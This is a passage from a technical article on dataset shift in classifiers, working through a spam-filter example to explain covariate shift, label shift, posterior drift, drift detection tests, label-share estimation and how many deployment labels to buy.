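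A yes-or-no feature could replace x, with "yes" wherever a positive label is more likely than not, which is above x = 1.31. In training, 72% of the "yes" cases and 17% of the "no" cases are positive. About 84% of deployment cases are "yes", so the training rates put the share of positive labels at 0.84 × 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.17, or about 63%. The true share is 13 points higher because deployment inputs tend to have larger values of x within both groups, which raises the positive rates to 85% among "yes" cases and 30% among "no" cases. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem, as even the best one gives only about 65%.

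An operator who ran the label-share test from the previous section on yes-or-no answers would therefore find posterior drift that is absent from the full feature. Tasche recommends averaging carefully estimated probabilities or combining the answers of many classifiers, each trained for a different trade-off between misses and false alarms. The combined answers approximate the full score, though Tasche notes that nobody had yet tested this method thoroughly for the purpose.

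### When dropping a feature helps

More features are not always safer, because an extra feature can introduce posterior drift. This cannot happen if the full set of features determines the label by a rule that never changes, since every posterior is then 0 or 1 regardless of the input distribution.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) show this in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. In both training and test data, digits 5 to 9 have label 1 with probability 75%, and digits 0 to 4 have it with probability 25%. The colour depends on the label, but this relation reverses between training and test data. In training, 85% of the pictures with label 0 and 15% of those with label 1 are red. In the test data, the figures are 10% and 90%.

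| What the classifier can see | Chance of label 1 in training | Chance of label 1 in test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A red 7 | 35% | 96% |
| A 7, colour unknown | 75% | 75% |
| A red digit, digit unknown | 15% | 90% |

Federici and colleagues' information measure of posterior drift is 0.219 for the pictures with both features, 0 with the digit alone and 0.283 with the colour alone. Discarding the colour lowers accuracy in training, where a guess based on colour is right 85% of the time and one based on the digit alone 75%. On the test data, the guess based on colour is right 10% of the time and the one based on the digit is still right 75% of the time.

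In the spam example, the mix of link destinations changed but each destination kept its relation to spam, so leaving out the destination made the posterior change. In the digit example, the relation between colour and label changed, so leaving out colour removed the change. Developers can seldom tell from a single training set which case they are in. The digit training data come from two sources, and the share of red among pictures labelled 0 is 90% in one and 80% in the other, which suggests that colour is unreliable. Without such a hint, compressing the features may discard the wrong one. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in every dataset, as domain-adversarial training does, can also increase posterior drift.

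### The causal argument

Causal knowledge may suggest in advance which conditional distribution will stay fixed. If inputs cause labels, some inputs can become more or less common without any change in how inputs produce labels. P(X) then changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed, so it makes sense to split by P(X). If labels cause inputs, the same reasoning favours splitting by P(Y), with P(X|Y) fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who take the distinction from Fawcett and Flach, give credit card fraud as a case where inputs cause labels, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They give medical diagnosis as a case where labels cause inputs, because the disease causes the symptoms.

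Federici and colleagues built two further versions of the digit data that differ only in this respect. In one, the sources contain different proportions of high digits, and the label depends on the digit. A high digit has a 75% chance of label 1 in both training sources. In the other, the sources contain different proportions of each label, and the digit depends on the label. A high digit has a 67% chance of label 1 in one source and a 92% chance in the other, although high digits make up 75% of the pictures labelled 1 in both. Looking for features with a stable P(Y|X) worked in the first version but failed in the second, where only features with a stable P(X|Y) cut the error without discarding all the information in the picture. These results come from optimising each criterion directly, and some popular methods based on the same criteria did much worse.

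The causal direction in the digit data is known because Federici and colleagues wrote the program that generates them. Real cases are less clear. A thief uses a stolen card differently from its owner, so one could equally say that fraud causes the behaviour. If thieves steal more cards and use them in the same way as before, a foreign purchase becomes more likely to be fraudulent, and an operator relying on a fixed P(Y|X) would miss the change. In diagnosis, a patient's record may contain both causes of the disease, such as smoking, and effects, such as a cough. If fewer people smoke, but smoking affects the risk of illness and illness leads to coughing as before, the probability of illness given both features stays the same. The change is then covariate shift, even though coughing is an effect of the illness.

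Where the change began matters in that example, and it also matters when two datasets differ because of how people collected them. Scott treats a disease classifier trained on volunteers and used on the general public as a case of covariate shift, which seems to conflict with the view of diagnosis as a problem where labels cause inputs. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, resolves the conflict with a condition that does not depend on causal direction. When one dataset is a selection from the other, the two differ by covariate shift (or not at all) if and only if, among cases with the same features, selection is unrelated to the label. Scott's assumption therefore holds if people volunteer because of their age and the classifier uses age as a feature, but it fails if they volunteer because of an unrecorded family history of the disease.

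Sometimes causation runs both ways. Poor health reduces earnings, and money buys better care, so a model that predicts health from wealth has no natural direction. In other cases nobody knows the direction. The choice of direction matters a lot when there are no deployment labels. Suppose the operator of the spam filter knows only that 75% of messages now contain links. Under covariate shift, half the mail is spam. Under label shift, all of it must be, because links appear in 75% of spam and only a third of legitimate mail. The operator should report both figures if there is no good argument for either direction.

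### One change under two names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for problems where inputs cause labels, and prior probability shift (label shift) only for problems where labels cause inputs. The same figures can therefore have different names depending on the causal direction.

| Change in the filter's mail | Split by P(X) | Split by P(Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links rise to 75%, spam rates for a and b fixed | Only P(X) changes: covariate shift | Both factors change |
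| Spam falls to 10%, mix of a and b within each class fixed | Both factors change | Only P(Y) changes: label shift |
| Links rise to 75%, spam stays at 40% | Both factors change | Only P(X\|Y) changes: "concept shift" |

The last row is the running example. If links cause messages to be spam, the example belongs to the group that Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider impossible to solve. If being spam causes messages to have links, it is an ordinary concept shift. The mail is the same in both cases, so the label "impossible" depends on the causal direction as well as the mail. The wide definition of posterior drift applies in both cases because the spam rate for b has changed, whatever the cause.

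### Why label shift preserves the ranking

Scott gives a short proof that label shift changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the densities of the inputs within the positive and negative classes, which label shift leaves alone. Since P(X) is their average, weighted by the label shares,

q(x) − p(x) = (π_Q − π_P) [p₁(x) − p₀(x)]

This is zero everywhere only if the two classes have identical inputs, in which case the features are useless. For the posterior, dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by π_P p₁(x) gives

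η_P(x) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − π_P)/π_P) × p₀(x)/p₁(x)]

and η_Q(x) is the same expression with π_Q in place of π_P. The two posteriors therefore differ at every input that occurs in both classes. Both also get smaller as p₀(x)/p₁(x) gets larger, so they rank the inputs in the same order.

In the label shift example, where spam falls from 40% of mail to 10%, the factor (1 − π)/π rises from 1.5 to 9. The ratio p₀/p₁ is 2.67 for a and 0.44 for b, so the formula gives 4% for a and 20% for b, and b still ranks higher. An operator who has time to check only a fixed share of the mail should therefore still check the messages with the highest scores, and does not need to know the new spam share. The result can also show that label shift is not the whole explanation, for example if an audit found that messages with links were now less likely to be spam than those without.

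### Factorizable joint shift

Some changes involve both inputs and labels. In an example by He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, developers want to predict people's health from their wealth across a whole society, but their training data come from a hospital, where sick people and rich people are both over-represented. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the difference. He and colleagues propose a family that contains both. In factorizable joint shift, the ratio of the two joint distributions is a product of one function of the input and one function of the label:

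Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = U(x) V(y)

Covariate shift is the case where V is constant, and label shift is the case where U is constant. With two labels, U(x) cancels out of the odds that an input is positive:

η_Q(x) / (1 − η_Q(x)) = k × η_P(x) / (1 − η_P(x)), where k = V(1)/V(0)

So the odds at every input change by the same factor k, and the ranking again stays the same. Under covariate shift k is 1, and in the label shift example it is 1/6.

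In the running example, with 250 messages of a, 750 of b and 400 spam messages in all, k is about 0.635. The spam rate falls from 20% to 13.7% for a and from 60% to 48.8% for b, which gives 34 + 366 = 400 spam messages. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, extends a result by Dong and colleagues that any factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. Here the label shift would first lower the spam share from 40% to about 30%, and the increase in links would then raise it back to 40%.

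This is a third explanation of the same totals, alongside a fall in b's rate alone and the change in where the links lead. Its advantage is that exactly one shift in this family fits a given mix of inputs and a given label share. Tasche proves this for two labels, under mild conditions, in the 2022 paper on factorizable joint shift. But if the operator does not know the label share, every share between 0 and 100% has its own k that fits the inputs equally well.

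He and colleagues recognise that, without deployment labels, their method could always fit the inputs by setting V to 1, which is covariate shift. To prevent this, they allow U to take only a limited number of values. On synthetic data based on the hospital example, their method had an average loss of 0.626, against 0.765 for a model with no correction and 0.600 for one trained on the target population. Four methods designed for narrower kinds of shift had losses of about 0.77. However, the data suit the method because the true U has only two values, one for rich people and one for poor people.

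Tasche concludes that the family is not much broader than the two shifts it combines. It excludes any change that reverses the ranking and, with two labels, any change in the posterior that leaves both P(X) and P(Y) unchanged. If half the messages still had links, and the spam rate moved from 20% to 30% for a and from 60% to 50% for b, the spam share would still be 40%, but the odds of spam would have risen for a and fallen for b.

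### Recording the choice before testing

The choice of features can make posterior drift appear or disappear, so an operator who chooses them after seeing the results can get almost any diagnosis. It is safer to write down the features and the split, and the reasons for choosing them, before running a test.

The record should first list the features exactly as the classifier receives them, after any rounding, merging or scoring. It should then list the details that the developers know about but left out. Training labels can show whether these details matter. If adding one changes the predicted probabilities, the reduced features are not sufficient, and a change in that detail could look like posterior drift. The operator then notes how cases entered each dataset, especially whether anyone selected them by label, and marks each feature as a cause of the label, an effect of it, or unclear.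 The operator uses these entries to choose a split, names the factor that should stay fixed, and states what finding would count against the choice.

| Entry | Record for the spam filter |
| --- | --- |
| Features | Whether the message contains a link |
| Known details left out | Where the link leads. This matters: the training spam rates were 40% and 80% |
| How messages entered the data | Random samples of all mail, in training and in the audit |
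| Direction | Labels cause inputs, because spammers add links to get clicks |
| Split and fixed factor | By P(Y), with P(X\|Y) fixed |
| Finding that would count against it | A share of links that does not match the audited spam share |

In the running example, such a finding appears immediately. If 40% of the mail is still spam and P(X|Y) is fixed, half of the messages should contain links, but three quarters do. The operator can rule out label shift and examine where the links lead, a detail the features left out. If the operator then adds the link destination as a feature, they should keep the first record with the new one, so that readers of the diagnosis can see that the features changed after the first test failed.

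## What can be learned before deployment labels arrive

The first deployment data to arrive are usually inputs without labels. In the running example, the operator can count 250 messages without links (a) and 750 with links (b) in every thousand, but cannot tell which are spam. The counts determine the deployment mix of inputs, Q(X), but not the share of spam in each group.

### Why every posterior fits the inputs

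If the deployment posterior is a function g(x) with values between 0 and 1, the density of positive cases at x is q(x)g(x) and the density of negative cases is q(x)(1 − g(x)). These add up to q(x) whatever g is, so every posterior fits the inputs equally well. With 250 a messages and 750 b messages, the spam rates could be 20% and 60%, 20% and 46.7%, or zero for both, and the overall spam share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Collecting more inputs gives more precise estimates of the shares of a and b messages but does not narrow that range.

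In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use a hypothetical pneumonia detector to show why training labels are not enough. The detector is trained on X-rays from a population in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. The detector has not changed, so the X-rays must have, but the true rate of pneumonia could be above or below 5%. Lipton et al. say the detector cannot be corrected without assumptions about how the joint distribution changed.

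Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club. Two test scenarios altered the loan features in the same way, but only one also altered the labels. Four monitors, which tracked the features and the model's scores, entropy and confidence, could not tell the two apart. When only P(Y|X) changed, their readings necessarily did not change at all, because none of the calculations used labels.

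Such a change can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. In a simulation described in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. When labels arrived immediately, a detector that used them raised an alarm soon after the fall began, but it raised none within the simulated period when labels took months or years to arrive, as outcomes in mental health care often do.

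### Testing for input change

A domain classifier provides a simple test of whether the inputs have changed. The operator takes equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, marks each with its source, trains a classifier on part of this data to predict the source, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sources have the same distribution of inputs, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. In the running example, the best rule guesses "training" for a and "deployment" for b. This is right for half of the training messages and three quarters of the deployment messages, or 62.5% overall. With 200 held-out messages, the standard error for random guessing is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 62.5% is good evidence that the inputs have changed.

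The domain classifier's probabilities also give the importance weights. In a pool with equal numbers of training and deployment messages, a message with a link (b) has a 60% chance of coming from deployment. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is the importance weight of b. For a, the odds are 0.5. A weak domain classifier can miss a real change, so an accuracy near 50% shows only that this classifier found no difference.

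A kernel two-sample test needs no classifier. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the test compares average similarity within each sample with average similarity between the samples. If x and x′ are training inputs and z and z′ are deployment inputs, all drawn independently, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

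For the spam filter, k can be 1 for two messages of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two training messages match half the time, two deployment messages match 62.5% of the time, and a training message and a deployment message match half the time. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.125. For numerical features, the usual choice is a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two inputs get further apart. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

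MMD between two finite samples is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, so the operator needs to know how large it gets by chance. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the inputs between the two samples, say 1,000 times, and computing MMD after each shuffle. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. The exact calculation compares every pair of inputs, which limits it to a few thousand rows. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used a faster approximation that turns each row into 200 numbers and compares their averages between the two samples. They ran it on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after injecting four types of drift. When the drift was strong, the test detected it 80.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. It was unreliable when they flipped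 fewer than about 0.6% of the labels.

In the test behind those figures, each row contained an artificial label as well as the inputs. Pullu and colleagues note that the test could therefore respond to a change in the labels even when every input stayed the same. They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on one column at a time. It raised an alarm at every point, with or without drift, because some columns behaved like identification numbers. A domain classifier has the same weakness, since a timestamp or serial number in the data can let it separate old messages from new ones perfectly even when nothing relevant has changed.

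Testing one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features occur together. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2022) drew 50,000 pairs of independent numbers and 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2. Each feature had the same distribution in both samples, and KS tests on the two features found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). Comparing the features' contributions to a model's predictions clearly revealed the change. Mougan and colleagues also use these contributions to show a change in the posterior, but this requires training a second model on the new labels, so the method cannot detect posterior drift before labels arrive.

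### Why an alarm is not a diagnosis

The posterior changed in the running example but not in the original covariate shift example. The inputs are the same in both, so any test on the inputs alone gives the same result.

An alarm is also a poor guide to whether accuracy has fallen. Suppose the filter blocks every message with a link and lets the others through, which is correct for 70% of the training messages. If the spam rate among messages without links is still 20% in deployment, the filter's accuracy depends on the spam rate among messages with links: it is 65% if that rate is still 60%, 55% if it has fallen to 46.7%, and 87.5% if it has risen to 90%.

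Large samples can make trivial changes statistically significant. With 100,000 messages in each sample, a rise in the share of messages with links from 50% to 50.5% is significant at the 5% level, although at the old spam rates it would raise the spam share by only 0.2 points. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

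Small samples cause a different problem for the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in finance and sums (q − p) ln(q/p) over bins of the data. In the running example it is 0.27, above the common alarm threshold of 0.2. But *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a comparison of five detectors, found that PSI raised almost constant alarms without any drift when batches had fewer than about 200 cases. With ten bins and a large training sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n cases, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50. Detectors with proper significance levels also produce many false alarms if they run often, about 18 a year for a daily test at the 5% level. Stricter thresholds reduced the false alarms in the comparison but made some detectors less sensitive.

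In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on harmful shifts. They tested 16 monitors on 14 datasets, using two pretrained models for tabular data, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. The kernel test detected most of the harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless datasets, including one about people's incomes on which accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

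Nguyen and colleagues' own monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the deployment inputs while staying correct on some labelled training examples. If the model can do both easily, the deployment inputs are probably unlike the training data, and CALD raises an alarm. Taking the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the harmful batches on six of the seven harmful datasets, and it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven harmless ones. On two other harmless datasets, bank marketing and diabetes, it almost always raised a false alarm. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since an operator would not know in advance which model to use, and Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting using known shifted data. They report that a fixed setting does about as well on average.

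They also explain why no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly. If the posterior is fixed, accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but the monitor also responds to movement elsewhere. It does not cover changes in P(Y|X). In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested D3M, an earlier monitor based on disagreement between models, on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset. It had few false alarms under harmless shifts.

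### Estimating the label share

The operator can estimate the deployment label share from the deployment inputs if they assume what stays fixed between training and deployment. Under covariate shift, the estimate is the average of a calibrated classifier's scores on those inputs, which is 50% in the running example.

Because calibration on the training data may not carry over to a new mix of inputs, *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) builds a correction into the estimate:

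estimated share = average of s(x) over deployment inputs + average of w(x)(y − s(x)) over labelled training data

Here s(x) is the score and w(x) is the importance weight. The method fits both on one part of the labelled data and computes the second average on another part, then rotates the parts. For the filter that outputs 0.4 for every message, the first average is 40% and the second adds 10 points, giving 50%, the correct figure under covariate shift. If the scores equal the training posterior, the second average is zero whatever the weights are, so either good scores or good weights are enough. If the covariate-shift assumption is false, the estimate can be wrong even when both are good. In the running example, the true share is 40%, but the corrected method still gives 50%.

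Under label shift, the method of Lipton and colleagues starts from a classifier's errors on training data. Suppose again that the filter blocks every message with a link. It blocks 75% of spam and a third of legitimate mail, and under label shift these two rates stay the same. If π_Q is the unknown spam share, the share of messages it blocks in deployment is

0.75π_Q + 0.333(1 − π_Q)

The filter blocks 75% of deployment messages, so π_Q = (0.75 − 0.333)/(0.75 − 0.333) = 100%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each class. The confusion matrix C lists how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in training, and the operator solves

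(share of each predicted class in deployment) = C × (ratio of new to old share for each true class)

For the filter, the ratios are 2.5 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Multiplying 2.5 by the old spam share of 40% gives 100% again.

Lipton and colleagues assume that P(X|Y) stays fixed, that every class in deployment also occurs in training, and that the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier blocks spam and legitimate mail at different rates. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise. The two-class formula divides by the difference between the two blocking rates, which is 0.417 here, so any error in the observed share of blocked messages becomes 2.4 times as large in the estimate. With 1,000 deployment messages, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.3 percentage points, even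 if the blocking rates are known exactly.

The operator can sometimes rule out label shift from the inputs alone. If the filter had blocked 80% of messages, the formula would have given an impossible spam share of 112%. More detailed features allow a better check. In training, links to well-known sites appeared in 25% of spam and 25% of legitimate mail, so under label shift they would appear in 25% of all mail whatever the spam share. In deployment, 62.5% of messages contain such links, so the operator can reject label shift for the detailed features. The operator can never rule out covariate shift from the inputs alone, because any mix of the inputs seen in training is compatible with a fixed posterior.

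An operator who reports both estimates, 50% and 100%, should not present them as a range, because the true share can be lower than both, as it is here.

### Estimates under different shifts: an experiment

González and colleagues compared six ways of estimating label shares on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Each training set had 5,000 reviews and each test sample had 500. The classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies, and they measured error as the average absolute difference between the estimated and true shares of positive reviews. For every setting, they repeated the training 10 times and drew 50 test samples each time.

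Three of the methods show the pattern. One averages the scores, and another inverts the confusion matrix. The third, SLD, also assumes label shift. It averages the scores, treats the result as the new label share, adjusts every score to that share by Bayes' rule, and repeats until the share settles. In the running example, the first average is 50%, the second is 58.7%, and later averages slowly approach 100%.

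The errors below, in percentage points, are for classifiers trained on samples with 50% positive reviews. In the first row, the training and test samples have the same proportion of book reviews. In the other rows, the training samples contain only book reviews and the test samples contain only electronics reviews.

| Test sample | Average score | Confusion matrix | SLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
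| Same products, 75% positive | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Electronics, 50% positive | 5.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Electronics, 75% positive | 10.7 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Electronics, 25% positive | 21.2 | 16.8 | 12.4 |

Averaging was best when only the products changed, and label-shift methods were best when only the label share changed. When both changed, the errors were sometimes very large. The results also depended on the direction of the product change. With 50% positive reviews, SLD was off by 20 points when the classifier was trained on electronics reviews and tested only on book reviews.

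When a new mix of inputs changes the label share but not the posterior, as in the original spam example, averaging scores gives the right share however large the change. González and colleagues advise averaging only if the share is unlikely to change much, which is too strict for covariate shift in general. They changed the share by selecting reviews by their labels, which also changes the posterior.

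In another test, they added or removed positive book reviews and kept the proportions among the other reviews fixed. They call this local covariate shift, although it also changes how likely a book review is to be positive. Label shift methods did worse than when both kinds of positive review changed together, because the typical positive review had changed. The average score improved slightly, but only because two errors partly cancelled out.

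The last test changed the star rating above which a review counted as positive. With equal numbers of reviews at each rating, a cut-off between one and two stars makes 80% of reviews positive, and a cut-off between four and five stars makes 20% positive. The reviews stay the same, so no method could detect the change, and every method's error grew with the distance between the training and test cut-offs. González and colleagues see no general way to identify the type of shift reliably. They are right when there are no deployment labels, except when the inputs rule out label shift.

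### Why factorizable joint shift leaves the share open

A broader assumption might seem to avoid the choice between the two estimates. But under factorizable joint shift, where Q(x, y) = U(x)V(y)P(x, y), every label share between 0 and 100% still fits the inputs. To see why, note that adding Q(x, y) up over the two labels has to give the observed density of inputs, so

U(x) = w(x) / [V(1)η_P(x) + V(0)(1 − η_P(x))]

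For any positive values of V(1) and V(0), this equation gives a U that reproduces the inputs exactly. The data therefore cannot determine V or the ratio k = V(1)/V(0) that multiplies the odds. In the running example, k = 8/3 fits the inputs as well as the earlier value of 0.635, but it raises the spam rates to 40% for a and 80% for b, which makes the overall spam share 70% instead of 40%.

Assuming covariate shift avoids the problem by setting k to 1. Assuming label shift avoids it by requiring U to be constant, which few values of V can satisfy. Tasche shows that the general family stays unidentified with any number of classes and advises caution with the method of He and colleagues.

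### Choosing which messages to label

A few deployment labels are more useful than a more elaborate analysis of the inputs if the operator chooses well which messages to label. Labeling only suspicious messages would leave the spam rate among the rest unknown, and a simple random sample may contain very few messages of the kind that matters most.

A good compromise is to divide the deployment messages into bands by the classifier's score and label a random sample within each band. For the filter, a and b are the two bands. The unlabelled data already show how much of the mail is in each band, so the operator can combine the results:

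estimated share = sum over bands of (band's share of mail) × (spam rate in the band's sample)

Suppose the operator labels 100 a messages, of which 20 are spam, and 107 b messages, of which 50 are spam. The raw spam share in the sample is 70/207, or 34%, which is too low because the sample contains too many a messages. The weighted estimate is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.467 = 40%.

Bands make little difference to the estimate of the overall share here. With 300 labels, the standard error is about 2.8 points for a simple random sample, and almost the same if the operator divides the labels between a and b in proportion to their share of the mail. The gain is larger for a classifier whose scores separate the classes better. Bands help much more when the operator wants the spam rate for one kind of message. If only 5% of the mail had links, a simple random sample would need about 2,140 labels to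 include 107 messages with links, while sampling within bands would need only 107.

With continuous scores, the operator should set the bands before seeing any labels. Comparing a band's spam rate with the average score of its sampled messages is better than comparing it with the band's old spam rate, because the mix of scores within the band may have changed.

Sometimes the operator doesn't choose which cases get labelled. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in wealthier areas, who find it easier to attend medical appointments and so are more likely to have a recorded diagnosis. If the operator knows each person's probability of having a label, weighting each labelled case by the inverse of that probability corrects the imbalance. Otherwise the operator has to estimate the probabilities from the features.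 This works only under the same condition as for the medical volunteers: among people with the same features, having a label must be unrelated to what the label is.

### How many labels to buy

The number of labels depends on the smallest change the operator wants to detect. Let p₀ be the old spam rate and p₁ the new one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the usual approximation is

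n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall in b's spam rate from 0.60 to 0.467, this gives (0.960 + 0.420)²/0.133², or about 107 labels. With only 30 labels, the operator would detect the same fall about a third of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that b's rate had not changed. Detecting a fall half as large, to 0.533, takes about four times as many labels, or 429.

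The developers estimated the old rate of 0.60 from 500 training messages, but the figure of 107 was calculated as if that rate were known exactly. Allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate raises the requirement to about 140. If they had seen fewer than about 110 training messages with links, the old rate would have been too uncertain for any number of deployment labels to give an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

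An operator who tests several bands also has to allow for the higher chance of a false alarm. With a and b each tested at the 2.5% level, b needs about 130 labels when its old rate is known. If the budget does not cover enough labels for every band, it is better to choose one or two in advance, favoring those that hold most of the mail or where mistakes do the most harm.

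## Measuring the two parts with deployment labels

Once the operator has labels for a random sample of deployment messages, they can compare the two posteriors. This is simple for the filter, where 60% of the training messages with links (b) were spam and 46.7% of the deployment messages with links are. Most classifiers have so many different inputs that no single one occurs often enough in either dataset to estimate its posterior reliably. The operator then needs a measure that pools the evidence from many inputs without counting a change in the mix of inputs as a change in the posterior.

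### How much an example reveals about its source

Suppose the operator mixes equal numbers of labelled training and deployment messages and draws one at random. Let T be the source it came from. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy, H, of another. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals the lowest average log loss any forecaster could achieve, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the true answer. With natural logarithms, these quantities are measured in nats.

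Before looking at the message, the operator can only guess 50–50, so H(T) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Knowing whether the message has a link lowers this to 0.659, and knowing whether it is spam as well lowers it to 0.654. The total reduction splits into the same two steps for any data:

I(X,Y;T) = H(T) − H(T|X,Y)

= [H(T) − H(T|X)] + [H(T|X) − H(T|X,Y)]

= I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X)

Federici and colleagues use this identity, the chain rule of mutual information, to divide dataset shift into an input part and a posterior part. The input information, I(X;T), is 0.034 nats in the running example. The posterior information, I(Y;T|X), is the information the label adds about the source once the input is known, and is 0.005 nats in the example. Under covariate shift it is exactly zero. A message with a link would then be equally likely to be spam in either source, so its label would add no information about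 which source it came from.

All of the 0.005 comes from messages with links. In the mixed pool, 40% of these come from training and 60% from deployment, so their pooled spam rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 46.7% = 52%. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p, the label of such a message carries

H(0.52) − 0.4 H(0.6) − 0.6 H(0.467) = 0.0086 nats

about the source. Messages with links make up 62.5% of the pool, which gives 0.0054.

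The chain rule also lets us write the total in the other order, as I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y), where the first term measures the change in P(Y) and the second measures the change in P(X|Y). The spam share is 40% in both sources, so I(Y;T) is zero and the whole 0.039 nats comes from the change in P(X|Y).

Posterior information also limits how well a single model can do on both datasets. Federici and colleagues measure a model's error as its extra log loss compared with the true posterior, and prove that

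training error + deployment error ≥ I(Y;T|X) / (1 − α)

where α is the smaller of the two sources' shares of the pool. With equal shares, the bound is twice the posterior information, or 0.0107 nats for the filter. A filter that gave every message with a link a 52% chance of being spam would achieve exactly this total. The old filter, which still says 60%, has no error in training and an error of 0.027 in deployment. A flexible model fitted closely to the training data will always be in the old filter's position, with all of the error falling on deployment.

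### Why the size depends on the measure

The input information is about six times the posterior information, yet the input change raises the spam share by 10 points and the posterior change lowers it by 10. Information does not depend on whether the inputs that became more common are related to the label. It also grows roughly with the square of a small change, so if b's spam rate had fallen half as much, the posterior information would have been about a quarter as large and the effect on the spam share half as large.

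Webb and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two labels, their measures are

input drift = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

posterior drift = Σ ½[p(x) + q(x)] × |η_P(x) − η_Q(x)|

The filter's input drift is 0.25, because a quarter of the mail moved from a to b. Its posterior drift is 0.625 × 0.133 = 0.083, so the input change is three times as large as the posterior change, rather than six times. Webb and colleagues weight the posterior drift by the average of the two input distributions so that the result is the same whichever dataset comes first. Weighting by the deployment inputs alone would give 0.10, and by the training inputs alone 0.067.

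These two parts do not add up to a total. In the running example, the total variation distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels is 0.25, the same as the covariate shift, so the posterior drift seems to contribute nothing to it. The parts do add up when measured with mutual information, but mutual information is harder to interpret.

Estimating total variation also requires enough examples of each input in both datasets. Webb and colleagues divide every numerical feature into five bins. One of their datasets, on Australian electricity prices, has five features and a record every half hour, so there are 3,125 possible combinations of bins but only 1,440 records in each 30-day window they compare. If a combination has one record in each window, and both outcomes are equally likely in both windows, the two records will have different outcomes half of the time. The measured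 posterior drift for that combination would then average 0.5 without any real change. Webb and colleagues also prove that total variation can only stay the same or grow as features are added, so in high dimensions many small differences push it towards its maximum of 1. They therefore map the drift in small subsets of features, which helps to describe a change but doesn't show whether the posterior given all the features has changed.

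### Estimating the information with two domain classifiers

The entropies in the chain rule are the losses of ideal forecasters, so one way to estimate them is to measure the losses of trained forecasters. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) does this by adding a second domain classifier to the usual one.

1. Take equal numbers of labelled training and deployment examples, discarding the surplus from the larger set.
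2. Train one classifier to predict the source from the input alone, and another to predict it from the input and the label together. A linear model also needs the products of the features and the label, so that the label can point to different sources at different inputs.
3. Use cross-fitting: split the data into parts, and predict each example's source with models that never trained on it.
4. Compute both classifiers' log losses for every example. Keep the predicted probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, so that one confident mistake cannot dominate.
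5. Subtract the first classifier's average loss from ln 2 to estimate the input information. Subtract the second classifier's average loss from the first's to estimate the posterior information, and use the spread of the differences to put a confidence interval around it.

For a legitimate message with a link, the ideal input-only classifier assigns a 60% probability to the message being from deployment. The ideal joint classifier, which also sees the label, assigns 66.7%, because legitimate messages with links have become more common. If the message is from deployment, seeing the label reduces the loss from 0.511 to 0.405. If it is from training, seeing the label increases the loss from 0.916 to 1.099. The posterior information is the average reduction in loss across messages, which is small because the increases partly cancel the reductions.

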